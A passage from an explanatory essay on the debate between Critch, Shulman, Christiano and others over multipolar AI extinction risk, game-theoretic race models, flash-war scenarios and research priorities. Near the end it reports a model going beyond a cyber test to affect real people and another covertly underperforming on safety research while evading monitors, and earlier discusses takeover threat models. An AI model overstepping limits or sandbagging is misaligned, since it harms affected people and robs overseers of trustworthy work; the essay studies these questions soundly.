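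AI advisers would need only modest alignment to give these warnings. Shulman had in mind systems that try to help their users and don't lie to them or murder them. He thought reasonably effective methods for building such systems would remove most of the risk. These advisers would also help each country's officials spot and suppress any AI company or AI product that tried to overthrow the government.

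However, the advisers have to speak up without being asked. In the experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, agents working in teams sometimes noticed that their program was harming patients, but explained the harm away or left it for someone else to deal with. An adviser that behaved like this would be no use to a president. But those teams did better when one agent was in charge of safety, and a government could easily give one system the job of watching for catastrophes.

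Shulman allowed two exceptions. AI might let tiny companies or countries match the great powers in AI or weapons of mass destruction before the great powers could stop them. There would then be too many parties to bargain with, and any of them might cause a disaster. The United States and China might also wreck the world by "knowingly taking gargantuan risks", even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

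### Why a state might hear the warning and carry on

A variation on the example of the two firms that drop human review shows how a state could knowingly risk human extinction. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race ahead with AI or hold back. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. But each country that races adds a probability *p* that everyone dies, an outcome both value at −95. Their advisers tell them exactly what *p* is.

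If the rival holds back, racing is worth 5(1 − *p*) − 95*p*, or 5 − 100*p*, and holding back is worth 3, so racing is better if *p* is below 2 per cent. If the rival races, racing is worth (1 − 2*p*) − 95 × 2*p*, or 1 − 192*p*, and holding back is worth −95*p*, so racing is better only if *p* is below about 1 per cent.

| Risk added by each country that races | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races |
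|---|---|---|
| **0.5 per cent** | Race | Race |
| **1.5 per cent** | Race | Hold back |
| **5 per cent** | Hold back | Hold back |

At 5 per cent, the countries don't need a treaty, because racing is a bad idea whatever the rival does. Shulman's comparison with nuclear war fits this case well. At 0.5 per cent, both countries race and each expects 0.04, although each could have had 3 if both had held back. Honest advisers would recommend a treaty, but they can't make the rival sign it or keep to it. If the countries faced the same choice every year and always raced, the chance of extinction within 50 years would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent.

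The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Leaders have a much stronger reason to stop when the danger is large and close than when it arrives a little at a time.

### Critch's replies

Critch expected the danger to build up through small changes. His story of the subculture A′, which cares more about efficiency than about people, was partly an answer to Shulman, because no single change in the story is big enough to make leaders or regulators step in.

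This describes human governments better than it describes governments with superhuman advisers. A capable adviser ought to be good at noticing slow trends, and an aligned one would tell leaders where the trend was going as well as how serious this year's change was. But leaders could believe the forecast and still put off acting, since one more year would add little to the risk. The members of A′ would also have aligned advisers, which would presumably help them look harmless.

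He also pointed out that competition law can stop rival boards from agreeing to slow down, since companies that agree to produce less can look like a cartel. That is a real obstacle for companies acting without governments, but it is a weak reply to Shulman, whose argument is about governments. Governments can make exceptions to competition law, and they can order every company to slow down without needing the companies' agreement.

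Agreements between governments are harder because no higher authority can enforce them. Critch asked Shulman whether he was saying that American and Chinese cultures would not race to the bottom in giving up human control of their technology, and if so, how confident he was. Shulman didn't give a number. He accepted that the two countries might gamble, but said Critch's stories of competing boards would be very hard to bring about without an extreme alignment failure in both companies and governments.

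Shulman called competition the main reason people would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. For example, a company might release such a system to avoid the alignment tax, and that system might outcompete everyone else's. He and Critch agreed that competition could contribute to human extinction, but Shulman thought this would mostly require misaligned systems.

### Critch's probabilities

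In 2021 Critch put the chance of human extinction this century from a race to the bottom between two or more cultures at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a unipolar takeover, in which one power seizes the world, at no more than about 3 per cent. He said both figures had fallen a lot in about three years, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

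By October 2024 he was far more pessimistic. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), he put the chance that humanity would survive the development of AI at about 15 per cent. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any work a person can, most likely before the end of 2029, and saw two main ways for people to die out:

| | Chance | When extinction would probably become inevitable |
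|---|---|---|
| **People lose control of one of the first few AGI systems** | 35 per cent | Before 2030 (28 of the 35 points) |
| **People keep control at first, then gradually give it up** | 50 per cent | 2030 to 2040 (40 of the 50 points) |

On the gradual path, AI would take over enough industries to run an economy without humans, and people would die of pollution, shortages, war or a combination. Critch expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

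The chance he gave to gradual, multipolar extinction seems to have been much higher in 2024 than in 2021, though the two years' figures don't measure quite the same things. Losing control of an early AGI system need not lead to a single ruler of the world, and his 2021 figure for a race to the bottom was a minimum.

The earlier figure doesn't contradict Shulman, because it describes the world Critch expected, while Shulman was talking about a world with aligned advisers. If good alignment removed two thirds of a 10 per cent risk, about 3 per cent would remain. The later figure of 50 per cent is much harder to reconcile with Shulman's view. Critch confirmed in the comments on the Alignment Forum version, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, that it covers only futures in which people don't lose control of the first systems. Those futures have a total probability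 of 65 per cent, so he thought that if humanity got through the first danger, it would still have a 50/65, or about 77 per cent, chance of dying out gradually.

Critch's main reason was that some people would let it happen. He called their attitude *successionism*, the acceptance of machines replacing humanity within our lifetimes. He expected 1 to 10 per cent of people to tolerate this. He thought they would gain power as the economy stopped serving humans, until AI replaced them too. Making AI more obedient wouldn't solve the problem, because AI systems might obey successionist owners. Critch estimated that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, already felt this way.

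That estimate comes from his conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not from a survey, and AI developers aren't typical of the people who run countries. One commenter replied that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power. On this view, the hard part is getting them to agree that extinction is coming and how to prevent it, and AI could help with both. A small minority could still win, but only by growing much richer or more powerful than everyone else. That depends on the earlier question of whether neglecting humans gives anyone a large competitive advantage.

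### A war that nobody's adviser saw coming

Another way to attack Shulman's argument is to suppose that the advisers are honest but wrong. One commenter rewrote Critch's flash war along these lines:

1. The leaders of rival countries wrongly believe that their AI systems are extremely good at military decisions, and delegate most of them.
2. The systems, which mostly try to do what the leaders want, decide that the best strategy is to threaten automatic retaliation on a hair trigger.
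3. They tell the leaders about these threats and persuade them, in good faith, that the strategy is sound and won't lead to catastrophe.
4. Something sets off the threats, and the war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that their best hope is to leave the machines in charge.
5. The systems are bad at bargaining and can't tell how determined the other side is, so they fight until humanity is extinct or civilisation can't recover.

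In this story, no adviser lies and no leader knowingly risks everyone's life, so it fits neither the usual charge of misalignment nor Shulman's exception for reckless states. By Christiano's definition, the systems are aligned but incompetent.

Shulman thought it implausible that countries would give such incompetent systems such complete and irreversible control, or that they would need to. If AI were powerful enough for leaders to let it launch nuclear weapons by itself, he expected that it would not be awful at forecasting the risk of giving it that power. Bargaining could still break down and end in mutual destruction, but this shouldn't usually be a surprise. The advisers should give *calibrated* forecasts, meaning that events they call 10 per cent likely happen about 10 per cent of the time.

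The commenter answered that leaders might see AI outperform people in many fields and wrongly assume that it was better in this one too. Competition might rush them into using it before anyone had tested it properly. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Once the war had begun, a leader who could still take back control might be afraid to, in case a moment's hesitation let the enemy win.

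Experience would correct this mistake very slowly, because catastrophic wars are rare. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of such a war at 1 per cent a year when it is really 10 per cent. The probability of ten years without a war would be about 90 per cent at the adviser's figure and about 35 per cent at the true one. A peaceful decade would therefore be only weak evidence for the adviser's estimate, though it might make a government much more confident in it.

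Shulman's expectation about forecasting now has some support. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the bots did worse:

| Round | Bot team's score per question |
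|---|---|
| **Third quarter of 2024** | −11.3 |
| **Fourth quarter of 2024** | −8.9 |
| **First quarter of 2025** | −17.7 |
| **Second quarter of 2025** | −20.03 |
| **Spring 2026** | −1.25 |
| **Summer 2026** | −0.26 |

The summer difference was far too small to show that the professionals were really better, though four of the ten each beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from its own test comparing AI with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of predicting world events.

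These results strengthen the premise that AI advisers would foresee trouble, and they make the good-faith flash war seem somewhat less likely. If a government in 2026 had AI that could run a war, that AI could probably also forecast one at least as well as the government's own analysts.

But the questions in these contests are much easier to learn from. In the spring round, a typical one asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and forecasters found out within months whether they were right. Some ForecastBench questions also show forecasters a market price. *The copier line*, an analysis of those questions, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it. A system could score well on them by copying the market. It couldn't do that with a new kind of war, and since nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction, a market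 price for it wouldn't mean much.

Governments would also have to know which systems to believe. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, even though the ten best bots nearly matched them. A good forecast would change nothing if leaders ignored it, or if each country expected the other to ignore its own forecast.

### Could aligned systems arrange the cooperation themselves?

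Aligned systems might be capable enough to work out how to cooperate on their own. One commenter asked why Critch's automated chief executive doesn't go to its board, explain what will happen if the world keeps speeding up, and propose a plan. It could then take the plan to other companies, whose executives might well be working on similar ones. Critch wanted researchers to develop better bargaining methods, but the commenter didn't see why well-aligned systems wouldn't develop them.

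Kosoy made the idea more precise by suggesting that people could ask the first aligned systems, which might be bad at cooperating, to design systems that cooperate better. The first systems would also have a reason to make themselves more cooperative if they thought there was even a small chance that others would do the same.

The example of the two firms shows why a small chance might be enough. Each firm got 1 when both dropped human review and 3 when both kept it. Suppose a firm's AI system could change itself to keep review only when dealing with another system that had made the same change. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival's system has changed, the firm expects to gain 0.05 × (3 − 1) = 0.1, so the change is worth making if the firm gives up less than that to make it.

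This works only if the systems can check each other. A rival that pretended to have changed would drop review while the honest firm kept it, and would get 5 while the honest firm got 0. If one rival in a hundred were an undetected fake, the honest firm would lose 0.01 × (1 − 0) = 0.01 on average, which is small. If half were fakes, it would lose 0.5, and the change would no longer be worth making. AI systems might be much better than people at proving to one another what they will do, but a company may not want to show a competitor how its system works.

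Christiano agreed with Critch that an aligned system won't necessarily bargain successfully. He expected coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems to resemble coordination among people, while Critch thought it would be fundamentally different. Kosoy found it plausible that solving alignment for one person and one system would be enough, but she had written earlier that even very capable AI might not be good at coordination, and she wanted more research on the question.

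Critch made a more general objection to Christiano in the spring of 2021. He thought giving everyone a powerful, loyal AI system would "turn up the volume" on what each person already wanted, and might speed up a destructive outcome. He granted that an extremely well-aligned system might redesign itself so that other people could see it was fair and beneficial, since its own users would need this too. But he would rather people built systems that way from the start than built ones that didn't fit into society and hoped they would change.

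That is sensible as a precaution, but it doesn't explain why the redesign would fail. If the systems are as capable and loyal as assumed, they should be able to make themselves easier to trust. But they may not have time, or their owners may not let them. An owner who benefits from secrecy won't ask for a more transparent system, and a system aligned with that owner won't insist on becoming one.

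### Help that may arrive too late

Shulman thought that aligned AI systems could do technical work on cooperation "when they are smart", and that the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between humans who were still developing AI. This limits his own argument, because aligned advisers can't help people avoid a reckless race to build the first powerful systems if nobody has finished building or aligning the advisers. Kosoy suspected that people would have to make sure aligned systems had a significant head start on all unaligned ones. If so, somebody would have to secure that head start without the aligned systems' help.

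How much the advisers could do afterwards depends on how fast events move. They would have the most time on Critch's gradual path. The commenter who thought most powerful people would oppose extinction usually worried that AI would improve human judgement too late to matter. But if people have many years of AGI before they lose control, there should be plenty of time to use it to improve their judgement. In the flash economy of version 1d, governments would have one to two years. In a flash war they might have minutes, so only an agreement made beforehand would help.

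For the same reason, another commenter considered the slow stories less dangerous than the fast ones, which require much less human stupidity. In the slow stories, people have to keep failing to coordinate for a long time, despite many chances to shut the systems down. History has no exact precedent for such persistent stupidity, though the responses to Covid and to the approach of the Second World War come close.

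AI could be of some use before it is superhuman. Some bots already forecast about as well as professionals, so a government could ask them which policies would reduce the risk of a race. But so far people have had to do the bargaining, and there is some evidence from 2026 of how well they are doing.

On 9 November, at a meeting hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron, several governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signers promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to develop a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models for dangers including loss of control. Developers also promised to build ways of shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. On anything more ambitious, the signers agreed only to consider "exploring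 whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The Dutch government's list has nine countries, including France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The counts may differ partly because the declaration remains open to new signers, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026).

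Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc notes that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. So the two states that matter most to Shulman's argument did not join an agreement that would have required very little of them.

This evidence weakens the premise that the great powers are few enough to bargain successfully. A bargain is easier with few parties, but one refusal can still ruin it. The evidence is not strong on what the United States and China would do if they expected to die, since their leaders may not believe they are in such danger. It does suggest that they won't reach an agreement early, as a precaution, and in the fast stories only an early agreement helps.

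## Which research should come first

Better negotiation methods and AI systems that governments could trust to explain the danger might each help governments reach an agreement early. Most people in the 2021 debate wanted some research on both, but they disagreed about which one the next person to join the field should work on.

Critch's answer starts from a distinction in ARCHES between the benefits of research and the benefits of deployment. Critch and Krueger expect discoveries about single/single delegation to help researchers who study the harder cases. Someone who can inspect one hospital assistant will find it easier to inspect three. But deploying a discovery can do harm. Suppose a breakthrough lets one person rely on one powerful system, and companies release several such systems to different customers. The systems start dealing with one another immediately, although their designers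 have only studied how each one behaves with its own user. Even though the breakthrough helped other researchers, deploying it harmed the world because research on multi/multi delegation hadn't kept pace.

Critch and Krueger admit that it is common sense not to release a powerful technology too early. They think the warning deserves special attention for single/single systems, which are so easy to copy that there is little time to study how they interact. People usually learn from releasing a technology too early, but they couldn't if the mistake killed everyone.

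They also warn that a method for aligning very powerful AI could make rival developers more willing to go ahead with such AI, which would speed up a race. And a method that works on weaker systems could give people false confidence about stronger ones. For example, people can switch off a simple machine when it misbehaves, but a powerful system might act to stop them.

### Critch's ratings

ARCHES doesn't rank its research directions. Five months later, Critch did rank ten existing fields. He scored how much each one helps existential safety, how much a researcher worried about extinction would learn from it, and how neglected it was or would become. He called the scores "entirely subjective". All are out of ten:

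| Field | What it studies | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | How to make a system's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| **Accountability** | How to hold people and institutions responsible for their systems | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| **Computational social choice** | How algorithms can turn individual views into group decisions | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
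| **Human-robot interaction** | How people and machines work together | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| **Fairness** | How to make a system's decisions fair | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| **Side-effect minimisation** | How to stop a system doing incidental damage | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| **Agent foundations** | The basic theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| **Multi-agent reinforcement learning** | How to train systems that interact | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
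| **Preference learning** | How systems can learn what people want | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Robustness** | How to keep systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Robustness and preference learning ranked last for helpfulness because companies already have strong reasons to pay for them. For example, a company would struggle to sell a robot that fails whenever the weather changes. Critch expected companies to use preference learning mostly to model customers so they could sell them products and show them advertisements.

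More controversially, he thought contributions to alignment were also generally unhelpful to existential safety, apart from what researchers learn by making them, because progress on alignment would bring powerful systems into use sooner and leave less time to negotiate treaties about them. In 2011 he had come to believe that deep learning would take off and create an urgent need for alignment work, though many AI researchers said it was too soon to think about that. In 2020 he worried that alignment would likewise take off and create a need for research on how AI systems fit into society, which many alignment researchers considered premature.

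The high scores mostly reflect Critch's view that research can make regulation possible. He uses *governance demand* to mean social or political pressure for AI to have or avoid some effect, such as pressure for it to be fair or not to cause human extinction. A company can resist such a demand by saying that nobody knows how to meet it, which is easier when the necessary methods are ten years away than when they are one year away. He therefore wanted computer scientists to guess what the public would demand over the next 10 to 30 years and start on the methods early. He also told them not to exaggerate how well the methods worked.

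Interpretability also scored well because companies and countries that use a lot of AI may become unable to understand one another, making agreements harder to reach and check. For accountability, he compared AI companies with drug companies, which need permission to develop a synthetic virus, have to follow standard safety procedures, and must let outsiders check that they do. In 2020 an AI company could develop something more dangerous in private under almost no such rules.

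His argument for computational social choice rests on a longer-term prediction. He expects that once developers can align a powerful system with its user, they will sell such systems widely. Society will then change too quickly for humans to monitor, so algorithms will have to keep other algorithms answerable to people. Somebody will need to work out what rules the overseeing algorithms should enforce.

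The scores don't simply rise with the number of humans and systems. Interpretability, which shares the top score, is a single/single field, and multi-agent reinforcement learning gets only 2. Critch thought the best multi-agent projects taught separately trained agents to cooperate, but worried that even these might help machines cooperate without humans. The following spring, he listed multi-agent learning first among the kinds of research his stories called for, and said he had promoted it heavily in the earlier post, though its low score there made this easy to miss.

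One commenter, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, doubted that a lack of research was holding regulation back. Regulators already require such companies to document how they develop and test their products, including any AI in them, and can keep a product off the market if the process isn't good enough. Governments could apply the same rules to other AI companies without any new computer science. This is a good reason to think some accountability could begin at once, but it is less convincing about interpretability, because developers can't write documents that explain a system's decisions to an auditor if they don't understand those decisions themselves.

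### Does alignment research only bring the release date forward?

Critch's low opinion of alignment research depends on how companies decide when to release a system. In a comment under the 2020 post, Christiano guessed that Critch imagined a company waiting until its system was reliable enough. Better research would then let the company release sooner, but would not make the released system more reliable. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, and might release a system once its combined reliability and speed were good enough.

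Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a system starts with 30 points for reliability and 40 for speed. Each year it gains 5 points of reliability and 10 of speed. Extra research raises the yearly gain in reliability to 10 points.

| The company releases the system when | Without the extra research | With the extra research |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliability reaches 40** | After 2 years, with reliability of 40 | After 1 year, with reliability of 40 |
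| **Reliability and speed add up to 100** | After 2 years, with reliability of 40 | After 1½ years, with reliability of 45 |

Under the first rule, the world loses a year of preparation and gets no extra reliability, while under the second it loses six months and gets a more reliable system. Critch confirmed that he meant the first rule. He thought reliability mattered so much in real decisions that one could roughly treat it as the only factor.

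He gave no data for this, and even if he was right, the level that companies wait for can change. Another commenter pointed out that better alignment methods might make governance demands legitimate, such as that companies not sell products that do things nobody wants. By Critch's reasoning, a government could insist on reliability of 60 once researchers had shown it was achievable, so alignment research would raise the standard as well as help companies meet it.

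### The next researcher

The argument resumed in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Critch wrote that the best thing an additional "deep-thinking researcher" could do was work on how companies and countries with powerful AI would bargain with and govern one another. He expected big technology companies to keep trying to make their systems do what they wanted, and said he would change his mind if they stopped trying.

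Christiano replied that in Critch's own stories the companies try to do this and fail. He gave several reasons why a few more people could make a difference:

- Hardly anyone was working on alignment at the time, so each new researcher was a large proportional increase.
- A field can't grow very quickly, so people who join early and train others can have a lot of influence over any large investment that comes later.
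- AI might advance so fast that nobody could solve the problem just in time without earlier work to build on.
- Companies might stop short of a safe level of alignment, since many customers would settle for the appearance of it.

The last reason is the most important. Even if companies spent heavily on alignment, they would pay for the kind that customers can see, so the reason would still apply. The first reason is the most likely to stop applying as the field grows.

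Christiano also thought Critch had overlooked the simplest argument for alignment research, which is that AI systems might competently do things nobody wants, and this becomes less likely if developers can control what their systems are trying to do. Critch had described two ways alignment might help existential safety. It could serve as a metaphor for governing AI's effects on the whole world, or people could use aligned systems to police dangerous technology, which he thought came close to taking over the world in the name of safety. Christiano added that aligned systems could also help people draft agreements, which would not involve taking over the world.

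He expected alignment failures to be the main difficulty in preserving human values in a competitive world, and thought that working on alignment was the easiest way to reduce it. He was sceptical of most of the technical work on coordination that Critch recommended. Multi-agent learning and computational social choice "would not be near the top" of his list. He preferred that people improve existing institutions directly, though he didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do it. He also favoured making AI better at the particular tasks that help society steer itself.

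In December 2021, Christiano told Filan, the host of the AXRP podcast, that misaligned systems made up perhaps half of the total risk as machines took over intellectual work from humans. The rest included AI manipulating people's views or helping to start a war. He regarded making systems better at cooperating or defusing conflicts as an improvement in capability that would also reduce risk. He and Critch therefore agreed that such systems would be useful, but Christiano spent almost all his time on intent alignment.

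Shulman shared Christiano's and Kosoy's doubts. He found it hard to reconcile Critch's stories with the idea that alignment research matters much less than research on cooperative learning, which he expected aligned systems to be able to do themselves. Critch had already called it a "terrible idea" to leave questions of social choice to future AI systems, because people who hadn't studied those questions couldn't tell whether the answers were reasonable. Another commenter similarly argued that leaders might be able to tell whether their AI was competent to handle a war only if researchers had already developed simulations and other tests for it.

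Rohin Shah, who summarised both men's stories for the Alignment Newsletter, thought that fixing either the alignment failure or the coordination failure would make the stories implausible. Suppose the chance of an alignment failure is 50 per cent, and the chance of a coordination failure, given an alignment failure, is 40 per cent. The chance of both is then 20 per cent. Reducing either figure by a tenth, to 45 or 36 per cent, lowers the chance of both to 18 per cent. On this view, a researcher should work on whichever failure they can make less likely by the larger proportion, regardless of which is more likely to begin with.

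Shah guessed that technical researchers could do slightly more good by working on alignment, all else being equal, but he thought a person's interest in the topic mattered more. He accepted part of Critch's premise about companies, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misalignment at only 10 per cent even if nobody made a special effort for the sake of the long-term future, mainly because companies had strong incentives to prevent one. But he was much more optimistic than Critch about how governance would turn out by default, so he didn't conclude that researchers should move into governance.

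By the end, each side had conceded a lot. Critch said he didn't want existing alignment researchers to switch unless they were naturally interested in multi/multi delegation. He agreed that, for any given release date, better alignment would be good and would complement better methods of cooperation. That doesn't resolve his original complaint, because he thought alignment research would change the release date. Christiano said he wasn't claiming that alignment was the most important thing to work on, only that it was among the best ways to deal with misaligned AI. He objected more to a researcher at CHAI telling CHAI's students not to work on alignment than to Critch's advice to established researchers. Critch wondered whether he would meet less resistance if he just encouraged people to work on both problems, and Shah thought he probably would.

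### What researchers believed in 2020

A survey from the same period shows how little agreement there was about the dangers themselves. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 of them replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that each of these scenarios had been responsible:

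- A single hostile system quickly became powerful enough to dominate the world.
- Several systems that had accidentally learned to seek influence took it from humans.
- Systems pursued goals that are easy to measure, and humans permanently lost some of their influence over the future.
- AI made a war between humans much worse.
- Somebody deliberately misused AI.
- Something else happened.

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and for "something else" it was 20 per cent. Although these medians were similar, respondents disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while 64 per cent of respondents gave at least three scenarios no more than 10 per cent each. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant that they had answered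 at random.

The first three scenarios involve misaligned systems, and the median respondent gave them a combined probability of 50 per cent. This is close to Christiano's "half", though he was describing his own view of the risk, not assuming that a catastrophe had happened. The survey gives some support to Critch's complaint that alignment wasn't the only problem worth attention. It can't show how many researchers believed in the production web, which wasn't one of the options and which Critch hadn't yet published when they responded. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also acknowledge that the scenarios overlapped. Even knowing precisely which danger is most likely wouldn't show where one more researcher could do the most good.

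In 2025, researchers returned to the question in work on *gradual disempowerment*, the idea that people could lose their influence little by little as AI replaces them.

### Are companies solving alignment?

Critch's premise is that companies will try hard to align their systems, and that they will succeed well enough without much outside help. The first part looks right in 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes nearly sixty pages to whether its models might be misaligned in ways that matter. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

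That decision is also evidence about how companies choose a release date. OpenAI held back a capable model because of its alignment, much as Critch's rule predicts. With better alignment methods, the company could presumably have released it sooner. But OpenAI was one of the richest AI companies and had every reason to succeed, and it still trained a model that it didn't consider aligned enough to sell.

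The evidence for the second claim is much weaker. Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to discover. Even so, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's reasoning on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and considered its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's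 internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

If the risk is low because the models are limited, it will grow as they improve unless alignment improves too. Some failures are already visible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The test ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models, so the results reflect the model's own behaviour more than what customers would experience.

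OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, bears most directly on the choice between the two kinds of research. It reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. The underperformance was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. But a model that hides its objections is not a reliable research assistant, and Shulman's plan to leave research on cooperation to aligned systems requires systems that will do the work properly or say that they won't. Until developers can build such systems, people who want that research will have to do much of it themselves, or at least be able to check it.
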